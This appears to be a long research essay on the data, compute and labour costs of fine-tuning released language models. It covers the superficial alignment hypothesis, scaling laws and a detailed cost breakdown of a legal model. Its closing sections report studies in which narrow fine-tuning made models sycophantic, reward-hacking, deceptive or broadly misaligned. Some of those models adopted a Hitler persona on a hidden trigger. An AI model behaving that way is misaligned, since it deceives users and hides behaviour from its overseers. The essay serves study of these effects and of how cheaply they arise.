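In the last row, narrow training closed more than half of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, which complicates the claim that factual ability doesn't transfer. But the test counts only exact matches as correct, so learning to answer in full, friendly sentences can lower a model's score on facts it knows, and training on two-word answers can raise its score without teaching it new facts. Part of the fall and part of the rise may therefore be due to format.

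Both camps can cite this study. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to extract them. They also argued that broadly matching ChatGPT with a weaker base model would take a dataset far closer in size to those used in pretraining, which supports the critics' view that teaching new abilities through fine-tuning takes increasing amounts of data.

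*MetaAI*, a 2023 forum post attacking the LIMA paper, argues mainly that the paper's evaluation was weak. The post points out that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, and that their headline figure of 43% against GPT-4 includes ties as well as wins. LIMA's answers won only 18% of those comparisons. Assuming that raters' preferences follow a bell curve, the post's author estimates that without ties LIMA would have won 29% of comparisons against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. The author also objects that the LIMA team tried their 30 sensitive prompts only on LIMA, so nobody can tell whether its 80% rate of safe answers was good for the time.

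Some commenters thought the post went too far. One argued that human ratings are generally better than benchmarks, which can leak into training data, and that GPT-4 was the hardest available opponent. Another noted that a general-knowledge exam such as MMLU measures abilities that this kind of training was unlikely to improve. That second point partly supports the critics, because a method that can't raise exam scores is poor evidence about where the abilities behind them come from. The comparison with Alpaca, which shared LIMA's base model, holds up best, since the re-estimate still puts LIMA clearly ahead. The claim that LIMA nearly matched the best systems of 2023 is much weaker.

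### How much data pretraining replaces

An older line of research measures the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning in the same unit. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They then worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without any pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred:

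D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 250 million, so pretraining on English was worth 250 times as much Python as the modifier supplied. With ten million characters, D_T rises only to 380 million, or 38 times the modifier's data. Pretraining thus supplies most of the effective data when the dataset is small, as LIMA's was, and a smaller share as the dataset grows. Because β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger raises D_T about as much as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data.

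The result also depends on the pretraining data. If half of that data is code in other programming languages, D_T in the same example is about 870 million instead of 250 million. But very small models with plenty of Python to train on did worse with pretraining than without it. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that pretraining had left the weights hard to change with further training. They measured only Python, and only next-word prediction, not training on questions and answers.

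Later work kept the power law but fitted it directly to the loss of the fine-tuned model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, used models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and up to 20 million examples of translation and summarization. They found that the loss L follows

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is another quantity, such as model size or the amount of pretraining data. E is a floor that increasing D or X can't lower. A larger model usually helped more than longer pretraining, and full fine-tuning gained more from extra examples than low-rank adapters did. The exponents varied so much between tasks that Zhang and colleagues could not give a general rule for choosing a method. They only suggested adapters for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions.

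*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term that comes close to what the two camps disagree about. It relates loss to the number of pretraining tokens p and the amount of fine-tuning data f:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

More pretraining shrinks the first term in the parentheses but not G, the "transfer gap". Only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss that comes from G. When G is large, collecting examples of the task is a relatively good use of money compared with more pretraining. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that G is small for most things people want from a model. That is plausible for a polite tone, which is common on the web, but less plausible for a company's internal procedures.

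*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) combines transfer with a fine-tuning law to decide how many examples to take from each domain. Its curves also fall quickly at first, then flatten.

The newest measurements make a universal exponent look unlikely. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. On Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the loss in every experiment, but the size of the gain depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. Repeating old examples was no substitute for adding fresh ones, because after about two passes through the data, loss on unseen examples rose, answer quality didn't improve and the models became worse at following general instructions.

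A modifier therefore can't work out a budget from an exponent in a paper. They would have to train on a few small portions of their own data and measure how fast the loss falls. Even then, they could predict only loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better answers among runs with the same model, data and recipe, but not across model families.

### Changes that go beyond format

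Some who reject the hypothesis still do not think post-training mainly adds new abilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a chassis and gain a lot of speed by improving everything around it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

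Lambert nevertheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples can substantially change a model and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but that those gains don't always carry over to harder abilities, which is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on the LIMA set alone. He also points to reinforcement learning on math problems, which can raise a base model's scores on a wide range of reasoning tests. In the November 2026 version of the book, he also limits his own theory that post-training draws out existing potential. He expects it to remain correct only for lighter recipes, such as those used to specialize a model, and not for the compute-heavy training of frontier models. Most people who modify a released model use lighter recipes, so this limit doesn't contradict the view that much of what they do needs little data and compute.

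Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread*, from November 2026, looks for the effects of post-training inside the model. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers worse. For two models whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage, he combined the early layers of one checkpoint with the later layers of another. This showed that the change arose during supervised fine-tuning and came from weights in the early layers. If post-training only changed how a model words an answer it has already computed, one would expect the change to be near the output.

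Post-training can also improve how a model uses what it represents. Several base models answered poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, even though classifiers could read the truth almost perfectly from their internal states, and post-training fixed this. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The models then got better at judging whether newspaper and textbook passages were written by humans or AI, but they tended to mislabel human chat messages as AI-written and AI chat messages as human. These are large changes in behavior, but the information was already in the model, and 2,000 labels were enough to change how it was used. The results are therefore stronger evidence against calling adaptation "superficial" than against the claim that it takes few resources.

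Some losses are also hard to describe as a change of format. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Post-trained models almost always did worse than their base versions. The average effect was small, but it grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next.

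### Two camps with different target scores

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that much of this dispute comes from an unstated assumption. They read Raghavendra and Lambert as taking the hypothesis to mean that a model which already has an ability should reach its best score after very little training. The definition Vergara-Browne's team uses fixes a target score before measuring program length, and does not imply this. On GSM8K, Olmo 3 32B gained only about six points from a program 275 times as long as the one that took it to 72%, and even the team's longest programs did not do much better. The team suspects that reaching the highest possible score takes much more information.

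A model can therefore reach 72% with little fine-tuning and still need much more to reach 95%. LIMA's supporters point to the steep start of the curve and its critics to the long, flat part that follows, and both can be right about the same model.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) applies a stricter test, counting knowledge as superficial only if a model can gain it when its final output layer alone is retrained. By that test, GSM8K takes more than superficial knowledge. In the same reply, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to draw the line at that layer. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, while other methods found shorter and more accurate ones.

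The reply doesn't explain what a model learns between 72% and 95%. Raghavendra and colleagues think the model is learning to reason better, since reasoning errors keep falling after the format is right. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that it is learning to use an existing skill more consistently. A power law in the number of examples fits either account. The news experiment distinguishes the two better, because pretraining can't have covered the events, but it used only 100 events and one dataset size, which is too little to show how the amount of data needed for new knowledge grows.

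The camps also measure effort differently. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of a program but not the work of finding it, while Raghavendra and colleagues count training examples. For someone who starts with only the weights, the number of examples is the better guide to the effort required.

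## The view that people, data and testing cost more than computing

Someone also has to write or choose the examples, settle on the training settings, work out why runs fail and check whether the finished model is better. On this view, such work costs much more than computing, whatever the modifier wants to change. The best-documented case is again Thomson-1.0-Large, which Thomson Reuters, the company behind the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news service, launched in August 2026. According to figures from Chen and colleagues, the final run cost under $450,000, about 1% of the $40 million program.

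### How far the $40 million can be broken down

Chen and colleagues also report that development took three months, but the $40 million was not the cost of three months of training. The three months began with the team's first experiments on Qwen3.5-397B, the Alibaba model it started from, while the team spent most of the money over "a meaningfully longer time period". Thomson Reuters (2026) writes that it changed the model underneath Thomson many times over several years. Accounting Today's *Thomson Reuters developing own AI foundation model* described the project as under way by March 2026, five months before the launch. Imperial College London, which helped build the model, calls the $40 million a development cost in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*.

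Chen and colleagues don't split the total between people and computing, but they give an upper limit for each. The technical team never had more than three dozen engineers and scientists, or more than 368 Nvidia B200 processors. Running all 368 processors around the clock for a year would cost about $16 million at $5 per processor per hour, the rate that the final run implies. Employing three dozen people for a year would cost about $14 million, assuming $400,000 each, including overheads.

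That comparison is close, so the answer depends on how long the team had the processors. Its records of data transfers to the GPU cluster cover February to August 2026. If the team had all 368 processors for only that long, they cost at most about $9 million, or less than a quarter of the total. The team also paid for computing elsewhere, such as running other models to generate data, so the figures support the view that people and data cost more but don't quite prove it.

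The count of three dozen also excludes the lawyers and other specialists who wrote and graded material. Chen and colleagues name 29 core subject experts in their acknowledgments and say there were too many experts to list in full.

### The final run, stage by stage

Chen and colleagues give the number of processors and the running time for each stage, and the product of the two is the stage's GPU-hours. Dividing $450,000 by the total gives a little over $5 per B200-hour. A B200's peak speed is about 2.3 times an H100's, so the run is equivalent to roughly 200,000 H100-hours.

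| Stage | Processors | Running time | B200-hours | Cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value realignment | 16, then 64 | 4 hours | 210 | $1,050 |
| Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens | 128 | 12 days | 36,300 | $182,000 |
| Preference optimization | 64 | 16 hours | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| RL, including reward scoring | 240, then 256 | 8 days | 50,500 | $253,000 |
| Total | | 21 days | 88,000 | $440,000 |

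The processors seem to have done far less arithmetic than they could have. For continued pretraining, the 6PD formula gives about 2 × 10^22 operations, taking P as the 17 billion parameters that Qwen3.5-397B uses for each token. B200s can do 2.9 × 10^23 operations in 36,300 GPU-hours, so utilization was about 7%, or 14% if training went through the text twice. Chen and colleagues estimate 85%, but that may be the share of time the processors were busy. At 40% utilization, continued pretraining would have taken about 6,300 GPU-hours and cost $31,000. Large mixtures of experts are hard to run that efficiently, but a better-tuned setup could make computing an even smaller share of the total cost.

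The table appears to leave out trial runs, which can easily cost more than the final run. For the preference training within realignment, the team tried two options for each of five settings, or 32 combinations. One run took 189 GPU-hours, so trying every combination on the large model would have cost about $30,000, nearly 30 times the figure for the whole stage.

Thomson's developers compared four learning rates for continued pretraining, using up to 200 billion tokens for each. They don't say which model they used. One full-length run on Thomson-1.0-Small, a 35-billion-parameter version, took 12,100 GPU-hours, so four such runs would have cost about $240,000.

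The team also searched for the best mixture of data for preference optimization, training and testing a model on each candidate. They could do most of this on the small model, but the mixture that worked best there did worse on the large model than one they had chosen by hand, so they had to continue the search on the large model.

### What the stages bought

The developers themselves measured the scores below. The middle column gives scores for Snowdon-1.0-Large, the model after realignment alone. It came from a lab that Thomson Reuters runs with Imperial College London.

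| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | After realignment | Finished Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Average of legal tests | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Realignment raised political neutrality by 34 points for about $1,050 of computing. Its preference training needed pairs of answers, some of which people wrote. Specialists questioned an early model about disputed political, historical and social topics, as well as ordinary subjects such as medicine and math. They corrected or rewrote its answers to fit the Public AI Constitution, an openly developed statement of how a model should behave. In each pair, the new answer was marked as preferred and the original as rejected.

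To get more pairs, the team had three open models rewrite Qwen's answers according to the same constitution. Another model removed rewrites that were outdated or evaded the question. The team trained on each pair only once.

The change had side effects. The score on Harvey's benchmark, a public test of multi-step legal work, fell by 14 points. The score on adversarial testing, which uses 11,167 prompts designed to draw out unsafe, misleading or otherwise bad answers, fell by 17 points. On the prompts about politics, the pass rate dropped from 97.8% to 72.4%, even though the separate test of political neutrality showed a large improvement.

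The robustness score combines two legal tests. In one, the user pushes the model to rely on an overruled precedent. In the other, the user leaves out facts the model needs, and the model should notice that they are missing. Scores on the missing-facts test hardly changed after realignment, so nearly all of the 24-point fall came from the overruled-precedent test.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that realignment largely preserved the model's abilities. On the checks they used to choose the final version, average accuracy over 18 benchmarks stayed within a point, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. They ran those checks with the model's written-out reasoning switched off, while the scores in the table were measured with it on. This difference can't fully explain the gap in results, because the adversarial score fell by almost 15 points with reasoning off as well.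 Someone who ran only the checks used to choose the final version would have missed most of the damage, which is a good argument for spending money on testing.

Realignment doesn't always cause such damage. Realigning the smaller Qwen3.6-35B took 49 GPU-hours, or about $250, and raised its political neutrality score from 78.5 to 91.5. Its adversarial and robustness scores each fell by less than two points, and its score on Harvey's benchmark rose by two.

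The later stages undid much of the harm to the large model and added gains, most clearly on Harvey's benchmark, where Thomson finished 15 points above Qwen. Robustness and coding stayed below where they started. The loss in coding came mainly from terminal tasks, where the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3. The score for fixing problems in real software projects fell only from 33.8 to 33.2.

Because realignment lowered some scores, gains measured from Snowdon can overstate the improvement over the original Qwen. Chen and colleagues highlight that the factuality of Thomson's legal research reports rose from 0.71 with Snowdon to 0.83 with the finished model, but the original Qwen scored 0.85. The finished model did improve on Qwen in completeness, which measures how much of the necessary content a report covers. That score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 in law and from 0.63 to 0.75 in tax.

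It is hard to tell which stages produced the gains because Chen and colleagues don't report the full set of tests after each stage. For continued pretraining, they and the data company DatologyAI selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third was Thomson Reuters' own documents, a third was rewritten versions of those documents, and a third was general text included to limit forgetting.

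Even so, this training damaged general abilities. Gentler versions, with adapters, lower learning rates or fewer tokens, did less damage but also taught the model less law. After post-training, none of them beat a model that had skipped the stage. The team succeeded by training hard and then averaging the new weights with the old ones, giving the new ones a fairly small share. Averaging takes almost no computing, but the team had to run many experiments to learn that without it, the $182,000 stage might have brought no benefit.

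Preference optimization was much cheaper and could target specific faults. In one set of news research tasks, the original Qwen answered without searching first 81% of the time, and these answers typically cited about seven invented web addresses. After the first of Thomson's two preference stages, which cost about $2,000 in computing, the rate fell to 14%. Continued pretraining took place between the two measurements and may have contributed to the drop.

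More than half of the GPU-hours went to reinforcement learning. The second part of this training, in which the model carried out complete legal research tasks with search tools, took about 35,000 GPU-hours. In a comparison on 45 tasks, a model's factuality score rose from 0.62 to 0.80 after this kind of training, and its completeness score rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Its reports became slightly less concise.

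### What the rest of the money paid for

No simple program can tell whether a legal memo is sound, so Chen and colleagues used other models to judge answers during RL, but experts had to specify what those models should check. Experts wrote queries only in their own fields. They had to have a clear idea of the right answer to each query and were told not to use AI to write the queries. For RL on political values, specialists also collected contested issues for more than 100 countries.

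Research tasks took more work. The question writers for the legal and tax tests typically had over ten years of professional experience. They researched each question themselves and then wrote yes-or-no items about what a good report should contain. The team rejected items that were too vague. An item on how arbitration differs from a decision by an independent expert, for example, had to state the particular difference that the report should mention, so that a lawyer from another specialty could grade it.

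Experts curated more than 11,000 items for 20 internal benchmarks. Chen and colleagues wanted their own tests because models may have seen public ones in training, and because the public legal tests didn't cover work such as drafting under a client's constraints. An AI model screened each item for obvious mistakes, then a senior reviewer checked the content. At an assumed one hour of expert time per item and $100 per hour, the set would cost about $1.1 million, over twice as much as the final run. The cost will recur because the team plans to replace items as models become able to solve them.

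The automatic judges needed testing too. On one set of legal questions, when a model gave each answer a single overall grade, its grades had a correlation of only 0.35 with those of four legal experts. When the team had the model check separately whether each claim in an answer was supported and whether the answer covered each required point, the correlation rose to 0.78. A team using the weaker judge could easily spend its RL budget making answers worse by an expert's standards.

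To test the finished system, 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks and compared Thomson's answers with those of OpenAI and Anthropic models without knowing which was which. They preferred Thomson's answers in 53 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the other model, and the other model's in 29 to 33%. But Thomson had access to legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models had web search, so the result reflects the company's content as well as the training.

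Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two, with puzzling results. On legal tasks, the full system beat a version with only news search by 57% to 24%, but roughly tied with the model on its own, 41% to 40%. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports another comparison, from the launch briefing. Thomson outscored two rival models when all three used Thomson Reuters content. With only the web to search, it was in their range but "certainly not the leader yet", one of its developers said.

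Most developers who modify models don't have content like that, and Chen and colleagues don't list it among the costs that make up the $40 million. Thomson Reuters had already built up decades of case summaries and practice guides, which anyone else would have to license or write. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* notes that the company has so far used less than 10% of its content for training.

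Infrastructure took a good deal of the engineers' time. The team kept its data with one cloud provider and rented processors from others, moving as capacity became available. Cloud providers charge for data that leaves their systems, so the engineers built a local store that fetched each file once and then served it to the processors nearby. They estimate that this avoided over $1.4 million in transfer charges between February and August 2026, about three times the cost of the final run. The estimate assumes that every machine would otherwise have fetched its own copy for every job, but a sensible team would probably have found a cheaper method.

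They also wrote 28 extensions to Nvidia's open-source RL software, some of them to fix serious problems. The RL method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. But the software grouped attempts by their whole conversation, including search results, which differed each time. Each attempt ended up in its own group, so the model had nothing to compare it to and learned nothing. They fixed this by grouping attempts by the user's first message. Someone who didn't know what to look for could have paid for days of processor time before noticing the problem.

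### What a second or smaller project would need

The main objection to using Thomson as a guide to costs is that Thomson Reuters can reuse much of what the $40 million bought, including the benchmarks, software and expert-written data. Thomson-1.0-Small, for example, drew on much of the same preparation, and its final run took about 35,000 GPU-hours, or $176,000. It scored 73.4 on Harvey's benchmark, up from 69.5 for the Qwen model it started from, and 98.5 on political neutrality, up from 78.5.

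Other people can also reuse some of the work. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Snowdon1.0-Large* is available on Hugging Face under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can download and use the realigned model, although its safety scores are lower. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that the large Thomson model remains proprietary, while the license for the small one covers academic and non-commercial use.

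Some modifiers may not need to train at all. Chen and colleagues had the original Qwen write three answers to each question and then combine them into one. This raised its average over four groups of tests, mostly legal, from 65.1 to 71.2, while Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. They argue that this supports training, because the extra answers make every query about four times as expensive. For someone with few queries, however, the result favors leaving the weights unchanged. The four groups didn't include Harvey's benchmark, where training had raised the score by 15 points.

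Thomson's developers also had unusually broad aims. They wanted better legal, tax and news work, different political values and no loss elsewhere, all in one model that could compete with those of the leading labs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026), Thomson Reuters itself first put the model into a tool for reviewing large numbers of documents and kept outside models for other tasks.

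A narrower project can leave out most of this. Hosted training services take over much of the infrastructure work, and a narrow classifier, which only sorts texts into categories, can cost a few dollars to train. But a small project doesn't necessarily spend a larger share of its budget on computing. If one person labels examples for eight hours at $50 an hour and then trains a classifier for $5, the labeling costs 80 times as much as the training, close to Thomson's ratio of almost 90. Computing can take a larger share when a company relies on RL at a very large scale, as Cursor did for its coding model Composer.

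## How much data it takes to change style, persona and values

A narrow change to a small model can cost less than a cent in computing. Goel and colleagues made more than 40,000 adapters for released models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to train a tool that describes what fine-tuning has done to a model. At the $2 per H100-hour they assumed, computing for the whole collection cost about $365. The table gives the cheapest and most expensive adapters of each kind.

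| Adapter | Training examples | Model | Seconds on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News event | 100 stories | Gemma 3 4B | 3.3 | $0.0018 |
| News event | 100 stories | Qwen3 4B | 3.7 | $0.0021 |
| Hidden topic | 270 questions and answers | Gemma 3 1B | 10.7 | $0.0059 |
| Hidden topic | 270 questions and answers | Qwen3 8B | 42.3 | $0.0235 |

The hidden-topic adapters make a model bring up a subject only after it receives a secret code. To produce examples for a subject such as the NBA, the team had GPT-4o-mini answer 270 general questions in the role of a fan. Training also penalized any change in the model's answers when the code was wrong or missing. A news adapter learns from 100 versions of a story about one invented event, all written from the same prompt.

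The hidden-topic adapters worked, but the behavior often failed to appear on individual questions. The team put the code before 20 new questions and had another model guess the topic from the answers. The guesses averaged 4.6 to 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 5 for closeness to the right topic. Guesses based on a single question averaged 2.8 to 4.1.

These prices exclude the cost of the data. Generating about 200 million tokens of news stories with GPT-4o-mini cost $120, about six times the roughly $19 spent on training all 8,860 news adapters for Qwen3 4B, although the team could reuse the stories for a second model. The prices also depend on custom software that trained 8 or 16 adapters at once on one processor. Training a single hidden-topic adapter for Qwen3 4B would cost 26 cents if it took as long as a full batch of 16.

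When people say that fine-tuning "changed" a model, they can mean that it sounds different, that it behaves differently on prompts unlike its training examples, or that the change lasts through long conversations and later training. Making a model sound different takes very little data. Changing its behavior on new kinds of prompts often takes no more, but it is hard to do without causing unwanted changes too. There is much less evidence that changes made with so little data last.

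### The chat models of 2023

Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) announced one of the first low-cost chat models, which the center built from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the training set's 52,000 instructions and answers for under $500. Training took three hours on eight Nvidia A100s, the predecessor of the H100, and cost under $100.

About two weeks later, LMSYS, a group of university researchers, announced a 13-billion-parameter model in *Vicuna* (2023). They trained LLaMA on about 70,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared online, so they didn't have to produce the data themselves. Training cost around $300, which would have bought at least 70 A100-hours at the rate Stanford paid.

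GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT's, in a test that its developers called "fun and non-scientific". This rating mainly shows that Vicuna sounded like ChatGPT. The imitation models of Gudibande and colleagues also sounded like ChatGPT but didn't match its knowledge.

### Political leaning

In 2023, David Rozado, a researcher who studies political bias in language models, showed that giving a model a political slant cost about as much as giving it a chat style. In a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, he described RightWingGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT family that he had fine-tuned to give right-leaning answers. He spent $300 on computing and used 5,282 prompts and answers, including some rephrasings by text-davinci-003.

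For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado trained a right-leaning model on 31,848 excerpts totaling 6.8 million tokens. The excerpts came from conservative magazines and books, along with answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to political questions. After two passes through the data, the model's results on four political questionnaires moved to the right. He also trained a left-leaning model on sources such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*.

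Rozado trained both through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the company could have refused to run the training. On a released model with 8 billion parameters, two passes over the same text would take one H100 about 27 minutes and cost $1.25 at $2.74 an hour, and the model's developer could not block it.

*PoliTune* (2024) reports a similar shift in a released model, Mistral-7B, with preference optimization. For each right-leaning answer, Llama-3-70B wrote an alternative that fitted the views of the Democratic Party, and training taught Mistral-7B to prefer the original. The alternatives were similar in length and made similar points, so the model couldn't simply learn to prefer longer answers or a different format. After training, the model scored further to the right in GPT-4's ratings and on a political questionnaire.

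A model might learn to answer questionnaires differently without changing much else. To check for this, Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked left- and right-leaning models for policy recommendations for the United States. GPT-4o-mini labeled the recommendations, and most matched the intended leaning. The models' behavior therefore changed on new prompts, but requests for policy ideas are close to the political writing in the training data. The test doesn't show whether the slant would also affect medical or legal advice.

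### Training a character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's whole manner, including the values it appears to hold. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. For each character they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One of the humorous character's statements is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics.

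A larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered them in its usual way. Preference optimization taught the small model to favor the in-character answers. This stage used about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and character.

The partly trained model then wrote training data about itself. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. One pass of SFT on these 12,000 texts completed the training. If the texts averaged 1,000 tokens, training the 8-billion-parameter model through both stages together would take about 40 minutes on one H100 and cost just under $2. These figures exclude generating the data and the work on the constitutions, which Maiya and colleagues revised after testing early models.

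The team tested whether the models would stay in character by adding instructions to drop any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier then predicted the character from each answer. Models given a character only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. The fully trained models stayed in character most reliably on average.

Another test started with an answer from the unmodified model. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The table shows how well the classifier recognized the intended character in the continuation, with 1 as a perfect score.

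| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference optimization and self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written data therefore made the character considerably more robust, and took some extra generation and a short training run. But the experiments didn't test conversations longer than two turns or the effect of further training on something else.

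Wording is weak evidence of a model's values, so Maiya and colleagues also tested the models' choices. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer without naming its choice. Another model judged from the answer which trait it had picked. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also moved away from opposing traits that the constitution never mentioned, which suggests that they had learned a general idea of the character.

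Changing Llama's persona didn't always change the content of its answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and casual versions all declined, as the original had, each in its own voice. The content did change with the malicious persona, which was meant to give subtly wrong advice. That version scored 53.9 on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, down from the original's 67.4.

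The team concluded that the other characters it tested had little effect on ability, but that seems to understate the changes in Qwen. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 with either the loving character or the one devoted to human flourishing. Its score on a common-sense test rose from 59.5 to about 70. The realignment that turned Qwen3.5-397B into Snowdon also had unplanned effects, so anyone modifying a model should expect to pay for broad testing even when the training costs a few dollars.

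### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this side effect emergent misalignment.

Changing a released model's style, persona or values takes little data or computing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes experiments that trained released Qwen and Olmo models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 or 6,000 examples of a single kind, such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice. A typical run in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100-class processor, costing about $1 to $3.40 at $2.74 an hour.

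Some single behaviors take even fewer examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that ten passes through about 20 examples made models with 7 to 20 billion parameters sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. It took about 1,000 examples to train models to reward hack, or get a high score by cheating on the task.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning brings out what a model already learned in pretraining. Twenty examples can't teach a model what flattery is, and insecure code contains no opinions about Nazis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also supports this view. It found that models' internal responses to test questions before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned their answers to those questions would be afterwards. The misalignment was broad, but far worse on some questions than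 on others.

How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on how the tester phrases the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Some tests used the plain questions, and others added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. In a related experiment, all the insecure code in the training data came in response to requests for teaching material. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

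| Training data | Test prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% insecure code | Plain | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% insecure code | Resembling code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | Resembling code | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code for teaching | Resembling the teaching requests | 0.3% | 7.1% |

A model trained on data that is 90% insecure code looks almost normal when asked plain questions, but it gives misaligned answers a quarter or more of the time when the prompt looks like code. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

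These rates come from closed models that the team trained through OpenAI's service, and the rates for a released model could be quite different. But Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

Very few examples can also train a model to adopt a persona only when a trigger appears. One training set combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions that asked for the same unusual answer format and whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After training, GPT-4.1 normally still identified as ChatGPT, but when a prompt requested that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

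The team then tried to stop the model from taking on this persona by adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In most runs, the model then rarely or never gave its name as Hitler when tested without an added instruction. When the tester included the instruction from training, it did so almost every time. Instructions that said the opposite sometimes had the same effect. A clean result on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a change to a model's values is limited to what was intended.

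### What later training leaves

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether the misalignment lasts by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the questions came with the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

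They emphasize that some misalignment survived, which matters for safety because a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. For someone who wants a change to last, it matters more that so little survived. Models trained on 90% insecure code had given misaligned answers about 25% of the time under the same instruction. Ten thousand ordinary conversations cost very little to generate and train on, so removing the change was almost as cheap as making it.

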